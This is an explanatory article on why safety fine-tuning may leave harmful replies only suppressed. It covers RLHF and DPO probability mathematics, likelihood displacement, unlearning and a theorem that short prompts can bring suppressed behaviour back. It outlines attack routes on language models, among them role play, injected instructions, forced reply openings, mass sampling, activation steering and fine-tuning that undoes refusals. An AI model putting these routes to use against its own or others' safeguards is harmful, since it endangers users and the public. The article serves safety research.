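# Shallow safety fine-tuning, adversarial steering and the fragility of unlearning

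## What safety fine-tuning does and the argument that it leaves models open to steering

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests. It comes after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns language, facts and skills from a very large body of text. Critics argue that safety fine-tuning makes harmful replies unlikely without removing them from the model, so someone who steers the model in the right way can still get it to produce them. A related argument is that unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or outputs, may only hide them. Both arguments are about the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs.

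### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write a reply, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a three-token reply has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model will produce it 36% of the time. A model therefore defines a distribution over all possible replies to a prompt, most of them very improbable, rather than a single answer, and each token added to the text changes the probabilities of what follows.

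Pre-training fits this distribution to human writing, which includes a good deal of abuse, bad advice and other harmful material. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the premise that the text contains enough such material for the resulting models to reproduce it. The training that developers do afterwards is called post-training, and it includes safety fine-tuning.

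The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example replies and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token in them. To teach refusal, they add harmful requests paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The ordinary examples in the mixture keep the model useful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the trade-off with a single weight on the refusals, which increases safety when raised but may reduce helpfulness. This training makes harmful replies less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of refusal, because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to one.

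Preference training does use the harmful reply, because it starts from pairs of replies to the same request, with one judged better by people or another AI model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods normally compare the new model with a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model, to keep it from drifting too far. The model learns safety from pairs in which the preferred reply is a refusal and the other is harmful. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to teach writing, instruction-following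 and safety together, with more than 100,000 pairs in all.

The largest developers publish less detail, but the outline is the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pre-training followed by post-training towards the values in a written constitution, and mentions crowd workers who help with preference selection. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which Anthropic uses in some of its tests.

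### Where an adversary can push

Adversarial steering means deliberately pushing a model towards behaviour it was trained to avoid. The most familiar way to do this is through the prompt. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models and a further eight commercial ones, names role play, injected instructions and automated search as the main methods in use. Where a service allows it, an adversary can also write the first tokens of the reply and let the model continue. The Huawei study singles out services that allow this as a safety risk. Researchers use the same technique, known as a forced opening, to test models.

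Sampling is a third route. The software draws tokens at random, so an adversary can change how it draws them or generate many replies. A harmful reply with a 1% probability will appear at least once in a hundred replies about 63% of the time.

The remaining routes change the model's internals. Someone can push the computation in a chosen direction by altering the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a text. Someone can also train the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a text box can try a prompt, but these routes require a copy of the model, or at least a service that offers fine-tuning to its customers. They therefore matter most for models whose developers publish the weights.

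### Measuring the effect

Researchers report most results as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful reply under a given attack. The rate depends heavily on how replies are judged. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to grade each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as harmful. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a different automatic classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5%, so rates from the two papers are not interchangeable. A model that fails on 3% of requests also has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful replies in a test of 100, so a measured rate of zero does not prove that the model never fails.

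Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, using the probabilities the model assigns rather than the replies it produces. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if it gives every token a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. High perplexity on a harmful reply means that the model gives that reply low probability. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on a set of harmful replies for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. It was 1.80 before any added safety training and almost the same, 1.82, after fine-tuning on refusals. After one kind of unlearning, it was 1.73 million.

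Perplexity can hide a large change in one token's probability, though, because it averages over the whole text. If each token in a hundred-token reply has probability one half, the reply's perplexity is 2. Cutting the first token's probability to one in a million makes the reply 500,000 times less likely but raises its perplexity only to about 2.3. A low perplexity therefore shows that most of the reply is probable once the model has started it, but is weak evidence of how often the model will start it.

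Researchers compare two models using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and a reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference is then about 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and it would be zero if the two agreed. The divergence of the reference from the fine-tuned model is about 0.51, so the order matters. Preference training uses KL divergence to keep a model close to its reference, and the rule-based reward method in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* does this by subtracting a penalty as the model moves away from it. Computing KL divergence for each token also shows where in a reply safety training has changed the predictions.

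Testing whether unlearning has removed knowledge requires measuring the model before unlearning, after it, and again after further training. For example, a model might correctly answer 80 of 100 four-choice questions on a hazardous subject before unlearning and 25 afterward, which is what guessing would give. If a short period of training on loosely related text then brings the score back to 70, most of the knowledge was probably still there. The return of unlearned material after further training is called relearning.

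### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on safety fine-tuning can be put in three premises.

1. Preference training lowers the probability of dispreferred replies without eliminating them.
2. A suitable context can raise what remains.
3. Safety training does not cover all the contexts that an adversary can reach.

Therefore a model that has gone through safety fine-tuning stays open to adversarial steering.

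Premise 1 is close to trivial if read strictly. The last step in a standard language model turns scores into probabilities that are all above zero, so no training can reduce a reply's probability to exactly zero. The more important question is how small the probability becomes, and that depends on more than the training method. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO on Llama 3.1 left harmful replies nearly as likely as before with one setting and made them extremely unlikely with another.

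A theorem supports premise 2. Wolf and colleagues proved that if a model still has some probability of showing an undesired behaviour, there is a prompt that brings it out. The proof assumes that the model acts like a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part, different enough for a text to favour one over the other. Whether real models are like that, and how hard the prompt is to find, are empirical questions.

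The evidence for premise 3 comes from how safety training carries over between languages. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems, notes that developers fine-tune mostly on English text. The effects carry over to many other languages, but in the models of that time they failed in some languages with little written material, and nobody could predict which ones. The argument depends heavily on this premise. If safety training reached every context an adversary could set up, the leftover probability would stay low in all of them, and it would hardly matter that it was not zero.

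The conclusion applies to the model, not to the product built around it. In describing its preparations for the 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists trained refusals as one layer alongside system-wide safety classifiers and offline detection of abuse. Models also differ in how easily they can be steered. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that new training methods had made Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals. OpenAI also reported fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more. Someone can accept all three premises and still think that steering such a model has become too much trouble for most people who want to do it.

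A natural reply to the argument is to remove the harmful material from the model instead of only making it less likely to appear. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) was among the first papers to propose this for language models. The method was appealing partly because it needs only examples of what the model should not produce. A better reason, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that attack prompts vary endlessly but the harmful replies they lead to draw on much the same knowledge, so a defence aimed at the replies has less to cover. The second argument challenges the hope that unlearning can remove this material.

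4. Unlearning aims at elimination: afterwards there should be nothing left for a context to raise.
5. Present methods may hide the material instead of removing it.

Therefore a model that passes its tests after unlearning may still be open to steering.

Premise 5 needs the word "may" because *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* reported only that unlearning by fine-tuning can fail to erase the knowledge fully, not that it always does, and the methods it surveyed date from 2024 or earlier. The very high perplexities that Zhang and colleagues measured show that the model now gives those replies almost no probability in the contexts tested, but they don't show what a little further training would bring back.

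### Four meanings of "deep"

Much of the dispute is framed around whether safety training is shallow or deep, and people use these words to mean at least four different things.

Depth can mean distance into the reply. Qi and colleagues (2024) call alignment shallow when it changes a model's predictions mainly in the first few tokens. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful reply's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001, but the rest of the reply, given that token, keeps a probability of 0.9. The probability of the full reply is then only 0.00009. If someone forces the reply to open with that token, however, the probability of the rest is still 0.9. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, but relies on the 2024 paper for that claim.

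Depth can also mean how far into the network training reaches, that is, whether it has changed how the model represents harmful knowledge or only a small part that triggers refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites studies that trace refusal to a small fraction of the neurons, or to a single direction in the activations. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that finding a part that governs some refusals does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

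Safety training can also be judged by its durability, meaning whether it lasts when someone trains the model further. *Beyond Safe Data* cites earlier experiments in which as few as ten adversarial examples undid it. Another measure is generality, meaning whether good behaviour holds across languages, long conversations and unfamiliar tasks. This is the same issue as in premise 3, viewed from the opposite side.

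A model's safety training can be deep in one of these ways and shallow in another. Qi and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after a reply has begun harmfully. Attacks that forced a harmful opening then mostly failed, so the safety training now reached well into the reply, but further fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo it.

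## Whether preference losses eliminate the outputs they rank lower

Premise 1 is that preference training lowers the probability of dispreferred replies without eliminating them. For RLHF, this follows from the training objective, as long as the rewards are finite. The premise is harder to assess for DPO, because its loss can fall while the dispreferred reply becomes more likely, yet on typical safety data the loss never stops pushing that reply's probability down.

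### The optimum of RLHF

RLHF trains a model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to reply y, p(y) the probability that the new model gives to it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises the average, over replies drawn from the new model, of

r(y) − β log( p(y) / q(y) )

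The log term averages out to the KL divergence of the new model from the reference, and β is the price of each unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the best possible p in closed form:

p(y) = q(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies sum to one. If we call the right-hand side t(y), rearranging gives r(y) = β log( t(y) / q(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels q and leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from t. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the best p is t.

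Because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, the new model at the optimum can still give every reply that the reference model could.

Suppose only two replies are possible, a refusal with a reference probability of 0.4 and a harmful reply with 0.6, and the reward model scores the refusal one point higher. The odds of the harmful reply against the refusal start at 1.5, and training multiplies them by exp(−1/β). The probability of the harmful reply falls to about 17% with β = 0.5, 1 in 15,000 with β = 0.1, and 1 in 320 million with β = 0.05. The reward gap is the same in all three cases, so whether the harmful replies that RLHF leaves in the model are a serious problem or a negligible one can depend on the developer's choice of β.

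Kang (2026) gives a general bound in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. If every reward lies between −B and B, no reply's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(2B/β). In the example, that factor is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The bound also means that this kind of training cannot make the model produce a reply to which the reference model gave zero probability.

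The KL penalty keeps the probability of a harmful reply above zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply, which would eliminate harmful replies along with nearly everything else the model can say. They interpret the optimum with the penalty as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Finite evidence never reduces the probability of a possible reply to zero, but a hard rule does. In their example of a chatbot that must never curse, the target distribution gives every text with a curse word zero probability and rescales the rest. A language model may be unable to represent such a target, but software around the model can imitate it by discarding any reply that breaks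 the rule and drawing another.

Real training also stops short of the optimum. RLHF trains the model on replies it generates, so harmful examples become scarce as training succeeds. Once the model gives the harmful reply to a prompt only 1 time in 15,000, a run that samples 10,000 replies to that prompt has about an even chance of never producing it.

### The DPO loss fixes only a difference

DPO starts from the same optimum and works backwards. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a judge prefers reply w to reply l is σ( r(w) − r(l) ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The rearranged optimum expresses each reward through the model's own probabilities. Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the loss for one pair is

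−log σ( β [ log( p(w) / q(w) ) − log( p(l) / q(l) ) ] )

The loss depends on log p(w) and log p(l) only through their difference. Suppose a refusal w starts with a log-probability of −10 and a harmful reply l starts at −12, and the starting model is also the reference. After some training, the log-probabilities are −5 and −10. The gap has grown from 2 to 5 and, with β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, but the harmful reply is now about 7.4 times more likely than at the start. The loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −15 and −20 instead, which would make the harmful reply about 3,000 times less likely than at the start and the refusal about 150 times less likely.

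The DPO loss is loose even though it is derived from the RLHF optimum. Rewards in RLHF have no fixed level either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every reply's reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. This is harmless in RLHF because the optimum covers all possible replies and their probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the probability of each. A DPO dataset usually holds only two replies per prompt, which together may account for a tiny part of the total probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the resulting problems to the loss not fully accounting for replies that are missing from the data.

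Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred summaries during preference training. Both tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama-3 8B, while the gap between them grew in each model. This shows that a falling preference loss is not evidence that the dispreferred reply has become less likely, although the study used summaries rather than harmful replies.

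### Why the two probabilities move together

Yuan and colleagues call the cause gradient entanglement. Each reply has a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise that reply's log-probability fastest. Its length measures how fast. A DPO step goes along the preferred reply's gradient, a, and against the dispreferred reply's gradient, b. If a and b point in similar directions, each half of the step partly undoes the other. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

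preferred: |a|² − a·b

dispreferred: a·b − |b|²

where a·b measures how far the two gradients overlap. Subtracting the second line from the first gives |a − b|², which is never negative, so a small step does not shrink the gap. The separate changes can have either sign. Take |a|² = 4, |b|² = 9 and an overlap of 5: the preferred reply changes by −1 and the dispreferred by −4, so both fall. Swap the two lengths and the changes are +4 and +1, so both rise. Only when the overlap is smaller than both squared lengths does the preferred reply go up and the dispreferred one down. With the original lengths and an overlap of 2, the changes are +2 and −7.

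Yuan and colleagues observed that the gradient for the dispreferred reply is often larger than the gradient for the preferred one, which makes it more usual for both replies to lose probability. A harmful reply can gain probability during DPO, but this is probably not the typical outcome.

Shared wording increases the overlap. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the replies were single words, "Positive" against "Negative", the probability of the correct one rose. When the same words followed the label in both replies, the correct reply's total probability fell, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. Gradients on the shared words were closely aligned, while those on the two labels pointed in opposing directions. However, the overlap they measured in these runs was too small for the theory to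 predict a fall, a mismatch they attributed to its first-order approximation.

### When training to refuse made models refuse less

A refusal and a harmful answer usually have little wording in common, so entanglement should be mild for such pairs. It becomes dangerous when a safety dataset contains pairs whose two replies are nearly the same. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred reply's probability while the loss improves. The lost probability must go to other replies. The displacement is benign if those replies are just as good, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

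In the simplest test, models gave a one-token reply to a single prompt, saying whether they agreed with a statement. Three small open models were first trained on the preferred answers with supervised fine-tuning, then trained with DPO to prefer one word over another. In every case, the preferred word's probability fell at some point during training, by between 0.21 and 0.96. In one model trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

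The model's last layer holds a list of numbers for each token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. When DPO trains the model to prefer "No" over "Never", it pushes towards the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction removes most of what the two words share, including the negation, so the result can point towards "Yes" as easily as towards "No". When the pair was "Yes" and "No", which have opposite meanings, Llama-3-8B still lost nearly all its probability on "Yes" (from 0.99 to 0.03), but that probability moved to other spellings such as "yes".

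The safety experiment had the same structure on a larger scale. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each generate two replies to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. An automatic judge labeled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one reply in a pair was a refusal, it was marked as preferred; otherwise, a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop on held-out prompts was similar. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the familiar tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

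For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so the loss mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Both refusals became less likely, and some of the probability they lost shifted to compliant replies.

Razin and colleagues identify the cause as similarity between the model's internal representations of the two replies. At each position in a reply, the network computes a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Their CHES score adds up the embeddings along each reply, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. On a general preference dataset, ranking pairs by this score matched the severity of displacement exactly, and training on pairs with low scores made the preferred reply more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other had almost no power to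 predict displacement.

The proposed remedy is to filter the data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards the preferred reply, also prevented the drop but improved refusal less than filtering did. DPO on human-labeled replies from a varied set of models avoided the problem too, and the preferred replies became more likely. The damage therefore came from the combination of the loss and the data. The risk is much lower for a developer who pairs clear refusals with clearly harmful replies.

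*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue for methods of this type, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to push the probabilities of both replies towards zero. However, displacement does not always make a model less safe. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) compared preference methods on eight families of open models, using a dataset built for safety training. DPO was among the safest methods on four sets of harmful requests, even though preferred replies became markedly less likely in the model whose probabilities they tracked. Models trained with DPO also refused more harmless requests. This suggests that much of the displaced probability went to other refusals, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues saw.

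Preference training can force the probability of preferred replies to fall. *MaPPO* (2025) reports an argument for this from a follow-up paper by DPO's inventors. Let p be the model being trained and q the reference model. If the preferred replies resemble samples from q, as they will after supervised fine-tuning on them, the average of log( p(y) / q(y) ) over those replies is minus a KL divergence. This average cannot be positive, so the replies' average log-probability has to fall as soon as p departs from q. The effect on safety depends on which replies gain the lost probability.

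### The squeezing effect

One answer is that the probability a preference loss takes from a lower-ranked output goes to whatever was already most likely. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, which turns the model's raw score for each token into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. When training pushes a token down, the gradient lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability.

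Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and one large training step pushes down the third. If the update is applied directly to the tokens' scores with a step size of one, the probabilities become about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token, which the update did not target, loses more than five times as much probability as the third, and the first gains all the probability they lose. Ren shows that the most likely token other than the target always gains probability, and that this squeezing effect tends to be stronger when the target is already improbable.

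DPO lowers the probability of one reply while raising that of another. Ren finds that the squeeze cancels if both updates apply at the same point in the text with equal strength. But the two replies soon diverge, and the updates then act in different contexts and no longer cancel. In a toy model with 16 tokens, repeated paired updates made the predictions more sharply peaked, while upward updates alone made them flatter.

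Ren found a similar drift in real language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. During prolonged DPO, probability fell for the preferred replies, the dispreferred replies and even unrelated text that was never in the training data. It rose for a sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position, which need not be grammatical. Ren links this effect to the tendency of over-trained models to repeat themselves.

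This implies that the effect on safety depends heavily on how the model responds to harmful requests before training. Squeezing should reinforce refusal if that is already the most likely response, but if the model is most likely to comply, making one harmful reply less likely may make another more likely.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that Ren's analysis describes single updates and may mislead about a whole training run. Using saved checkpoints, they measured whether the downward half of the loss was moving the model towards the replies it gave at the end of training. In DPO on prompts like those in the training data, the downward half had no clear effect of this kind, and most of the movement came from the upward half. On related but different prompts, the downward half moved the model away from its final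 replies early on and towards them later. Squeezing was a steady influence only in an unlearning method that has no upward half. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, likewise attributes squeezing to badly regulated pushes against replies that are already improbable, not to preference training as such.

One of several fixes is DPO-Positive, a variant described in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) that keeps the preferred reply's probability from falling. Ren instead trains the model on both replies before DPO, so that the dispreferred reply is no longer improbable when DPO starts to lower its probability. After four rounds of DPO, the resulting model beat one trained with the standard method in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. In safety training, this method would first teach the model to produce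 the harmful replies, and Ren warns against using it where the dispreferred text is sensitive.

### The case that DPO does eliminate

The derivation for RLHF assumed finite rewards, but safety data can violate that assumption. If every judge prefers the refusal to the harmful reply, the Bradley-Terry model has to assign that preference a probability of one, and σ reaches one only when the reward gap is infinite. The optimum then gives the harmful reply a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes the criticism by Azar and colleagues (2023) that, when preferences are deterministic, the KL penalty stops having an effect and DPO overfits the data.

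The loss also shows this directly. On a pair with a consistent winner, it keeps falling as the gap widens and approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity, so no finite gap minimizes it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes the related point that DPO enforces closeness to the reference model only at the optimal solution, not during training. Taken at face value, then, DPO does aim to eliminate the rejected reply, and premise 1 is wrong about its target.

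In a finite training run, the push to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected replies weakens as the gap grows. Its strength is proportional to σ(−βm), where m is how far the gap has widened since the reference model. At β = 0.1, the strength drops to 1% of its maximum when the rejected reply has become about 10²⁰ times less likely relative to the preferred one. At β = 0.5, it reaches that point at a factor of about 10,000. Spread evenly over a 200-token reply, a factor of 10²⁰ cuts each token's probability by only about a fifth. How evenly it is spread depends on where in the reply the training acts.

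IPO, from the same paper by Azar and colleagues, sets a finite target for the gap instead of widening it indefinitely. Its loss, (m − 1/(2β))², is smallest when the gap m equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, and in the earlier example with two replies, the harmful reply's probability would settle at about 1%. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, IPO avoided over-refusal but improved safety only a little, whereas DPO improved it a lot. Each method used its published default settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a target. The results are still consistent with the idea that DPO's safety comes partly from widening the gap further than careful regularisation would allow.

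When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered β to 0.01, DPO damaged the model's writing so badly that its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. They also found that changing β did not predictably control how far a DPO model drifted from its reference, so the RLHF formula's relation between β and the remaining probability is a poor guide to DPO in practice.

DPO acts directly only on the replies in its dataset, and a harmful answer can take an enormous number of forms. Raheja and Pochhi stress that methods which learn from a fixed dataset get no signal about replies outside it, while RLHF can at least penalise whatever the model currently produces. DPO can still affect other harmful replies indirectly, because they share weights with the ones in the data. The overlap of gradients that entangles a preferred reply with a dispreferred one should also make paraphrases of the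 dispreferred reply less likely. But the size of this effect depends on how similarly the model represents the replies, and nothing in the loss guarantees that it will reach other harmful replies.

### Elimination as a matter of degree

None of these methods, including unlearning, can reduce an output's probability to exactly zero, because the softmax gives every output a positive probability. The simplest unlearning objective minimises the log-probability of the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues note that this has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further. The unlearning method they tested lowers a reply's probability more slowly once it is well below its reference value, much as DPO slows down once the gap between the preferred and rejected replies is wide.

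The difference between eliminating harmful replies and only suppressing them is therefore a matter of how far a method lowers their probability. The same method can do either at different settings, as RLHF did in the two-reply example with β at 0.5 and at 0.1. A harmful reply with a probability of about 1 in 15,000 would turn up about 68 times in a million requests. At 1 in 10²⁰, it would almost certainly never turn up by chance. Each probability applies only to the prompt on which it was measured.

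## Whether a small remaining probability can be raised by a prompt

Premise 2 is that a suitable context can raise whatever probability of a harmful reply remains after training. A theorem by Wolf and colleagues supports this premise, and the prompt it requires can be only a few sentences long. The theorem does not cover every model that retains some probability of a harmful reply. For example, it does not cover a model that reliably recovers from a bad context.

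### How a prompt reweights a mixture

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and a model's score after a given prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They then split the model's distribution over texts into two components:

model(s) = α · bad(s) + (1 − α) · good(s)

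Here bad(s) and good(s) are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components assign to a text s, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Such a split is always possible; for example, one can sort the sources of the training text into two groups. The substantive assumptions are about how the two components behave.

Although α is fixed, the weights that apply to the next sentence depend on the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one after a prompt s are

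α / (1 − α) × bad(s) / good(s)

Suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million, and it is 100 million times more likely than the other component to produce the text of the prompt. After the prompt, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the ill-behaved component, and the model writes almost as if it were the only component, although the network itself has not changed.

The theorem depends on two more quantities. The first, β, measures how far apart the components are, and is unrelated to the β that weights KL divergence in RLHF and DPO. For text drawn from the ill-behaved component, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence must on average exceed β, however long the text already is. Each additional sentence from the ill-behaved component then typically multiplies the odds in favour of that component by at least e^β.

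The other quantity, γ, is a negative number that caps the ill-behaved component's score. This cap must hold after every possible prompt.

### The main theorem

If a model meets these conditions, then for any positive ε there is a prompt that brings its score below γ + ε. The prompt needs a length of

(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

To prove this, we draw a text s of n sentences from the ill-behaved component. The average of log( bad(s) / good(s) ) over such texts is the sum of n divergences, so it exceeds βn. At least one text must reach the average, and that text is more than e^(βn) times as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one.

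The second step uses this factor to bound the model's behaviour. After the prompt, the weight left on the well-behaved component is at most (1 − α)/α × good(s)/bad(s). Scores run from −1 to +1, so the model's score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most twice this weight. If good(s)/bad(s) is smaller than αε/4, the difference is below ε. The length in the theorem is the number of sentences needed to make the ratio this small.

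With α = e⁻²⁰ (about 1 in 485 million), β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2.4 sentences. Reducing α to e⁻⁴⁰ (about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷) raises it to only about 4.4, and a component with a weight of 1 in 10²⁰ needs a prompt of about five sentences. The length grows slowly because each sentence multiplies the odds, so the bound depends on α only through its logarithm.

The change is also abrupt. Suppose each sentence multiplies the odds by exactly e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and α is e⁻²⁰. After one sentence, the ill-behaved component still has a weight of about 1 in 22,000. After two, the components have equal weight, and after three, the ill-behaved one has 99.995% of the weight. A safety test that used only one-sentence prompts would find almost nothing wrong with this model.

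### System prompts, conversations and best-of-n selection

Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to three common protections. All three lengthen the prompt an adversary needs, but none rules out such a prompt.

A system prompt is a fixed instruction that the developer places before the user's text. It counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the adversary has to outweigh it. A system prompt of k sentences adds

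(β′/β) k + (σ/β) √(k/δ) + 1 sentences

to the bound. Here β′ is a ceiling on how much an average well-behaved sentence counts in the other direction, σ² measures how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For one behaviour, Wolf and colleagues estimated β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35. With these values and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence system prompt adds 19.5 sentences. The growth is roughly linear, so the adversary can keep pace with a longer system prompt by writing more.

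In a conversation, the opposing evidence comes from the model's own replies, because a refusal stays in the context and makes further refusals more likely. The adversary must therefore write an amount proportional to the total length of the model's replies, plus smaller amounts for chance variation and for each extra turn. If β′/β is 1.5, the adversary must write at least six more sentences to offset a four-sentence refusal.

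Best-of-n selection means generating n replies and returning the one that scores best. A bad reply gets through only if all n are bad, so the adversary must make the weight on the well-behaved component about n times smaller, which takes (log n)/β more sentences in the prompt. With β = 10, generating 1,000 replies to every request would require a thousand times more computation from the developer and about 0.7 of a sentence more from the adversary. The theorem assumes that the developer can score replies perfectly.

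### The experiment on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. The well-behaved component was Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta already trained with RLHF. For the ill-behaved component, they fine-tuned a copy of that model on statements that display a bad behaviour. They report two behaviours in detail, a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and both are much milder than the behaviours usually requested in safety tests.

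They drew text from the misbehaving copy and compared how the two models continued it. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed high as the text grew longer, which suggests a β of about 20. The estimate for the immigration statements was about half that.

Next, Wolf and colleagues gave the chat model longer and longer prompts from a misbehaving copy and measured whether its predictions converged on the copy's. Under the mixture theory, the divergence between the two should start at about log 1/α, fall by about β with each sentence and then level off near zero. The measured curve had this shape. Its starting height and slope implied a switch after about three sentences, close to the point where the chat model's replies turned bad according to their hand labels. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence, far less than the bound allows for. Across the behaviours studied,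 they estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30, or a starting weight between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion.

The agreement is encouraging for the theory, but the two measurements used prompts in different text formats. Wolf and colleagues chose one format because the chat model still behaved well when given it, so the model could stand in for the well-behaved component. They chose the other because it made the chat model misbehave. Prompts in both formats contained the same kind of bad statements. If the chat model were a simple mixture that included the misbehaving copy with a weight in the estimated range, a few sentences in either format should have made it misbehave. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on more than how much bad text it contains, and estimates of α from one format may not apply to another.

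### Whether RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to reach

Wolf and colleagues repeated the convergence test on the pre-trained version of Llama 2 13B. Its estimated β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They infer that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer by lowering α, but easier to reach by raising β. They call this an open conjecture.

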